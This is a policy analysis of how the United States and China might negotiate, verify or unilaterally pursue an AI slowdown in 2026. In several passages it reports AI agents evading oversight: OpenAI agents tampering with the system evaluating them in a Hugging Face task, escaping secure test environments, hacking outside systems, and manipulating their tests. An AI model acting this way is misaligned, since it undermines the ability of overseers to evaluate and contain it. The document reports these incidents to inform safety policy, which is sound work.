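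AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often replace technology. An auditor who could read the code and watch the experiments would learn much more than a power meter could show. But the auditor would also learn how to build the models, and access to companies would not reveal a secret military project.

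Most of the methods that would protect those secrets still need years of work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the on-chip and network devices until researchers have made substantial progress. Engineers still have to build sensors and tamper-proof cases, set up computers that both sides trust, and pay skilled attackers to try to defeat them. Methods for checking what a model is doing while it runs, without reading its users' data, may take longer to develop, and small research projects may never be possible to check fully.

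Some of this work can start before anyone agrees to slow down. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. American and Chinese researchers have already written about the problem together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026). Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, which could begin with a single data centre in each country running ordinary commercial work. The two governments would find out how often the equipment raised false alarms and how much the inspectors learned that they weren't supposed to.

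## What agreement could the United States and China accept?

The United States and China would have to agree on the terms of a slowdown before anyone could verify it, and they would start from unequal positions. The United States has the best models and about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries stopped development on the same day, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the stop lasted. China would want terms that let it catch up, and many Americans fear that outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

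### Which kind of slowdown favours whom?

Suppose each country's best model improves by one point a month and the American one is seven points ahead. Three kinds of agreement would affect that lead differently:

| Agreement | What happens | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop for two years | The gap stays at seven points | Seven months behind when development resumes |
| Both go at half speed | The gap stays at seven points | 14 months behind |
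| Neither may go more than five points above today's best model | The United States reaches the ceiling after 5 months, China after 12 | Level |

If both countries developed AI at half speed, the American lead would double in time even though the terms sound fair, because China would need twice as long to cover the same distance. A ceiling on AI capabilities would remove the lead once China reached it. It would also give American developers seven months for safety work while China caught up, but they would need to be confident that China would stop there too.

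The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the five-year pause from 2035, mixes these designs. As Gan describes it, both countries would stop developing AI once it reached the level of top human experts and would make their research transparent, which would help whichever country was behind. But Gan's calculations assume that both stop on the same day, so the leader keeps its lead in them.

### How much would each side demand?

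Suppose safe advanced AI would be worth 100 in total, while a disaster would leave both countries with nothing. A race has a 20 percent risk of disaster, and if it ends safely, the winner gets everything. The United States has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China.

If a joint slowdown cut the risk to 5 percent, the two countries would have 95 units of benefit to share. China would accept any share above 24 units, or about 25 percent of the total. The United States would let China have up to 39 units, or about 41 percent. China would therefore reject a freeze that left it with 10 percent, and the United States would reject an equal split.

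A smaller reduction in risk leaves less room for a deal. If the slowdown cut the risk only to 15 percent, China's share would have to be between 28 and 34 percent. Overconfidence could make a deal impossible. If the United States thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning and China gave itself 45 percent, they would demand 64 and 36, for a total of 100, which is more than the 95 available.

James Fearon made a similar argument about war in 1995. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer, but they may miss it because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep their word. Trust would be a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because once China had caught up it could demand better terms, and the United States could not easily get its lead back.

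Diplomats would have to bargain over things like the number of chips each country may own, the level of a ceiling, or access to the best models, because they can't write percentages of future benefits into a treaty.

### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will never accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual slowdown. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development.

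In the example, if the threat of throttling cut China's chance of winning a race from 30 to 15 percent, China would settle for 13 percent of the benefits instead of 25. But the United States would then expect to do better in a race, so the most it would concede would fall from 41 to 28 percent. The threat would therefore get the United States better terms without widening the range of possible deals. It would help most if American politics ruled out generous offers, because China would accept an offer of 20 percent with the threat but reject it without.

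China is not buying many of the chips it is allowed to have, which weakens any threat to withhold them. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Threatening to cut off chipmaking tools or rented computing power would have more force. But the United States already restricts both, so it would have to tighten those limits or offer to loosen them. Loosening them would give up part of the lead they are meant to protect.

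Carrying out a threat to ordinary trade would hurt both sides, which would make a deal more attractive to both but the threat less believable. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, and that China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply. It adds that supply chains rerouted around earlier American tariffs.

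Throttling could also confirm Beijing's suspicions. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with CCTV, China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country. Thorbecke therefore wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They warn that China may start racing if that story becomes widely accepted.

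The best reply is that the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so more pressure would cause little further loss of goodwill in Beijing. Relaxing those restrictions might be the most valuable thing Washington can offer. A May 2026 column in Townhall blamed a lack of leverage for the failure of the first official AI talks between the two countries, held in Geneva in May 2024. But such an offer has value only if China believes the United States will keep it, and American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2025.

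### Brakes that don't require trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, would avoid negotiating over speed. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
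- increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing.

Wagman argues that the two countries need to agree only on avoiding catastrophe, since neither would benefit from losing control of AI. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military use.

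Her plan resembles a ceiling, so it should appeal to China more than a freeze would. The leading country would normally trigger the warnings first and have to wait while the follower kept going. The United States therefore has good reason to object, unless American officials believe the next step is dangerous enough to justify waiting.

Some of the warning signs have already appeared. Companies use AI for a growing share of their research. Wagman cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond a task involving the AI company Hugging Face and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. An agreement signed today would have to either slow development immediately or set its triggers above current levels. Without access to the companies, outsiders could check few of the signs other than the use of computing power. Test results that show no warning signs would also be weaker evidence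 if models can manipulate the tests.

Wagman doesn't expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides do better by complying. One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, whose risk group she used to chair. It assesses countries' rules and publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Such lists work well against small economies that need foreign banks. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, and few countries are in a position to shun either of them over AI.

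### Reducing the danger without slowing down

In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Julian Gewirtz, a former White House adviser on China, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, write that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst risks.

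This approach avoids the bargaining problem because it does not change the American lead. Both governments would like to keep powerful models away from terrorists, for example, and neither would fall behind by cooperating on that. Slowing the race would require a separate agreement.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests some first steps. American officials could brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. Both countries could also publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models. The think tank argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. But methods for getting a model to follow instructions also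 make it more useful, so companies may not want to publish them.

Narrow cooperation can lead to broader agreements. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and two months later they signed the partial test ban. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but officials who had just settled one problem were in a better position to tackle another.

### Could the threat of sabotage do the job?

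Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may restrain one another without any agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that tries to dominate the world through AI, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none should gain from a crash programme.

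The idea is attractive because it needs no treaty and would give a government with peaceful plans a reason to let outsiders see them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend steps to keep the rivalry stable, such as telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

Choosing that trigger would be hard. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and nobody knows which training run would lead to dominance. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival became dominant, an attack has an even chance of preventing this, and the attacker would lose 10 units from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile once the state thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival is close to dominance. At 25 percent, it would attack even though it thought the rival was probably not close. If it would lose 60 units from retaliation,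 it would not attack even if it was certain, so its threat would not deter the rival.

Retaliation could easily escalate beyond what either side intended. An attack on a data centre would cut off hospitals, banks and perhaps military systems that used it, so the victim might not recognise it as a limited strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should show restraint in its own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would probably harm it severely. On this view, the prospect of sabotage is a reason to reassure rivals before they are tempted to attack.

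Sabotage might also achieve little. If a country's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, destroying a fifth of it would set the country back by less than three months, and destroying half by about nine. Secretly corrupting a model might work better, but only until the developer found the problem. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the victim would learn to spread out and hide its work.

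The threat is therefore most useful against an open, sudden bid for dominance. It does little about steady progress by several companies, which is how frontier AI usually advances. It also requires good intelligence about what the rival is doing, and a state with that intelligence could probably verify a treaty too, at least for large projects.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Neither government began 2026 with much enthusiasm for limits. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this leaves open whether Bessent would drop his objection or find another if China became willing to pause.

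China set conditions too. According to the think tank, a CCTV post that many took as an official signal laid down two conditions for the September talks. The governments should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The think tank argues that the United States already mostly meets the second condition because, for example, it had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but had not restricted Chinese open-weight models.

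It also suggests that fear of losing power could lead the Communist Party to negotiate. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's rule, and the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about models from Chinese companies. If so, China has a reason to want limits on the leader in AI, even if it must accept some itself.

U.S. and Chinese officials held talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards on AI, but Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

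On 26 September both governments announced the channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due in November. The White House's fact sheet calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name sounds more ambitious than the talks are. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

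The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for September. The two governments delivered the first, an "AI red phone", and part of another, regular meetings on how to pace development. They promised more talks but did not say that pacing would be on the agenda. They did not announce the other three, which were a shared definition of a security threat, a promise to publish safety research and a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI.

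### Would anyone use the incident channel?

It is unclear which incidents either government would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A government might hesitate to report that its own model had escaped, because the report would reveal both a weakness and a new capability. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, with rules on when to report and what information to give. The AI channel would need similar rules, but an escaped model may be harder to detect than radiation.

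The two countries also have a poor record of answering each other in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The new channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, such as one country believing that a runaway model's cyberattack was a deliberate attack by the other. It would not slow AI development in either country.

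### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

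A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower promise would let a drone choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would forbid. Bessent did not say which version Xi had accepted.

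China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave Beijing's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. The two accounts compare as follows:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
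|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign Ministry statement, September |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign Ministry statement, September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's remark to NBC | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remark to CNBC | Not in Xinhua's report |
| AI under human control | Bessent's speech on 10 November, as a topic for the dialogue | Xinhua's report of what Xi said |

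Xinhua's omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since short official reports leave out a lot. But when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. The promise Bessent described would cover far more weapons and is much less well documented.

None of these statements commits either country to slow down. The only items that both governments put in writing are the incident channel and the dialogue, which concern communication. The guardrails could eventually include a limit on development, but they have no content yet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, though Ng quotes a consultant who thinks farm trade will be easier to advance than AI or chips.

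### Efforts by other countries

Some other governments have already reached an agreement without the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta also did not sign.

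On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can put the subject on the agenda but can't make the United States or China accept inspectors. China has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads a separate group on AI supply chains, Pax Silica.

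Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further, though slowly. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Even a strict treaty would restrict only how armed forces use AI.

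## Can companies, voters or legislatures slow AI within one country?

The United States could slow its own companies without an agreement with China. With a lead of four to eight months, it could work on safety for roughly that long before China caught up. American companies, courts, voters and politicians will decide whether to use any of that time for safety, and they have been arguing about it publicly since September 2026.

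### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

The argument began on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

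He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

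- Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check how the companies train models and whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

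In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Only the first reason depends on China, so he would probably oppose a halt even if China had no AI companies.

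The November essay also outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed outsiders test it, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government would block models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

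### Who agreed, and who should decide?

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (Gupta 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

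Agreement of this kind is easy to give. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July had already explained that each company finds it hard to act on such agreement because all are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

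Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what colleagues at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

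The November essay partly answers this, because Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block models. It doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic, which already does much of what he would require of others. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would transfer the decision from companies and governments to a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world. The assembly might be more impartial, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

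### What Anthropic has done so far

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

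Delaying a large pretraining run by six weeks has a small effect because other work continues. Researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve post-training and use existing models to write code. The chips meant for the large run can do other jobs in the meantime, and the run can use whatever researchers learn before it starts. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 7 percent faster, working without it for 42 days would put researchers less than three days behind.

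Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This should matter more than the pretraining delay if the company continues it, because it affects every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The longer delay is about a third of the shortest one Amodei hopes for. During each wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

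The table compares Lifland's median estimates with the American lead. For the waiting periods, the estimates are of the delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a four- to eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 percent |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | 12 to 23 percent |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 44 to 125 percent |
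| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 to 24 months | 150 to 600 percent |

The lead would shrink by less than this, because China would slow down somewhat too. A wait of 60 to 90 days may therefore be close to the longest that the United States could risk alone. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would help restrain China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

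Others want more than pacing. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician, earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the lower speed to 85. Even six more generations of models would add only 84 days of waiting.

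Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without such a commitment, but Anthropic chose the delay's length and terms.

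An accident can also make a company pause. In September OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### Is it legal for companies to slow down together?

A slowdown that covered all the American companies would remove much of the pressure on each, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

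The evidence of an agreement comes from the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies can reply that endorsing an idea in public is not an agreement, since they settled no terms. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.

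AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some critics of big business agree with the administration on this point. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse".

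The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for every kind of cooperation. One position under debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can already recognise genuine and narrow cooperation on safety. Sharing test methods would be easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. The simplest solution would be a law ordering every company to slow down, because the companies would then be following a government order rather than an agreement among themselves. Even the four subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or to a company slowing down by itself.

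### The White House prefers self-policing

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should also check the monitoring and report to an independent committee of the board.

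The accord creates no legal duties and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, self-policing had recently failed at one of the companies that signed.

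The accord could still make a later slowdown easier, because outside auditors would learn how to inspect a frontier company. The US government can also act more forcefully when it wants to. Parekh says it intervened in June, keeping Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's. Those measures delayed customers' access but did not stop the companies from developing new models.

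### Congress, voters and the November elections

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much tougher proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. According to their summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries to agree.

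Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models arguably already do, and an agency would have to supervise the destruction of banned systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

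In November the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Casar now wants to start with a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI probably didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and the Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him, which takes two-thirds of each house.

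Public opinion in the United States favours a slower pace. In late September, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

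*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, while slightly under half considered competing with China highly important. Respondents didn't have to choose between these aims, so some who want a slower pace might change their minds if they thought China would take the lead. They also showed little trust in the politicians who would have to act, since 39 percent said neither party would handle AI well.

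### How China restrains its own companies

China already regulates its AI companies, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep it from producing material that threatens the state or social stability. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content.

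These rules can delay a product, but they exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China. No published Chinese rule limits the computing power a company may use for training or requires it to wait before using a new model in research. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 lists loss of control among AI's risks, but it is not binding. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for very wide use of AI devices and agents by 2030.

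China's Communist Party could slow the country's AI companies quickly if it wanted to. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a huge industry within months. But it saw tutoring as a burden on families, whereas it considers AI essential to economic growth.

### Has "China will not stop" decided the argument?

Fear of China has mattered most at the top of the American government. Ortutay and Sanders say Trump resists a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, and Amodei gives a similar reason for rejecting a halt. Opponents of a long pause have a strong case, because the United States could lose its lead if it delayed for a year.

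But most of the obstacles so far have been domestic. Officials resisted an antitrust exemption because they suspected the companies of protecting themselves from competition. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competitors, and its closest competitors are American. Trump also dislikes regulating the industry, and on the day he signed the accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI.

Anthropic's pretraining delay sets the company back a few days, while the American lead is several months. If China were the only obstacle, all the leading American companies could adopt a wait of at least 14 days and stay ahead. Prasad and Welch would reply that losing any of the lead is dangerous. That danger is a reason to weigh each delay against the safety it provides, but it cannot explain why the government has refused even to require the outside audits that the companies have already accepted.
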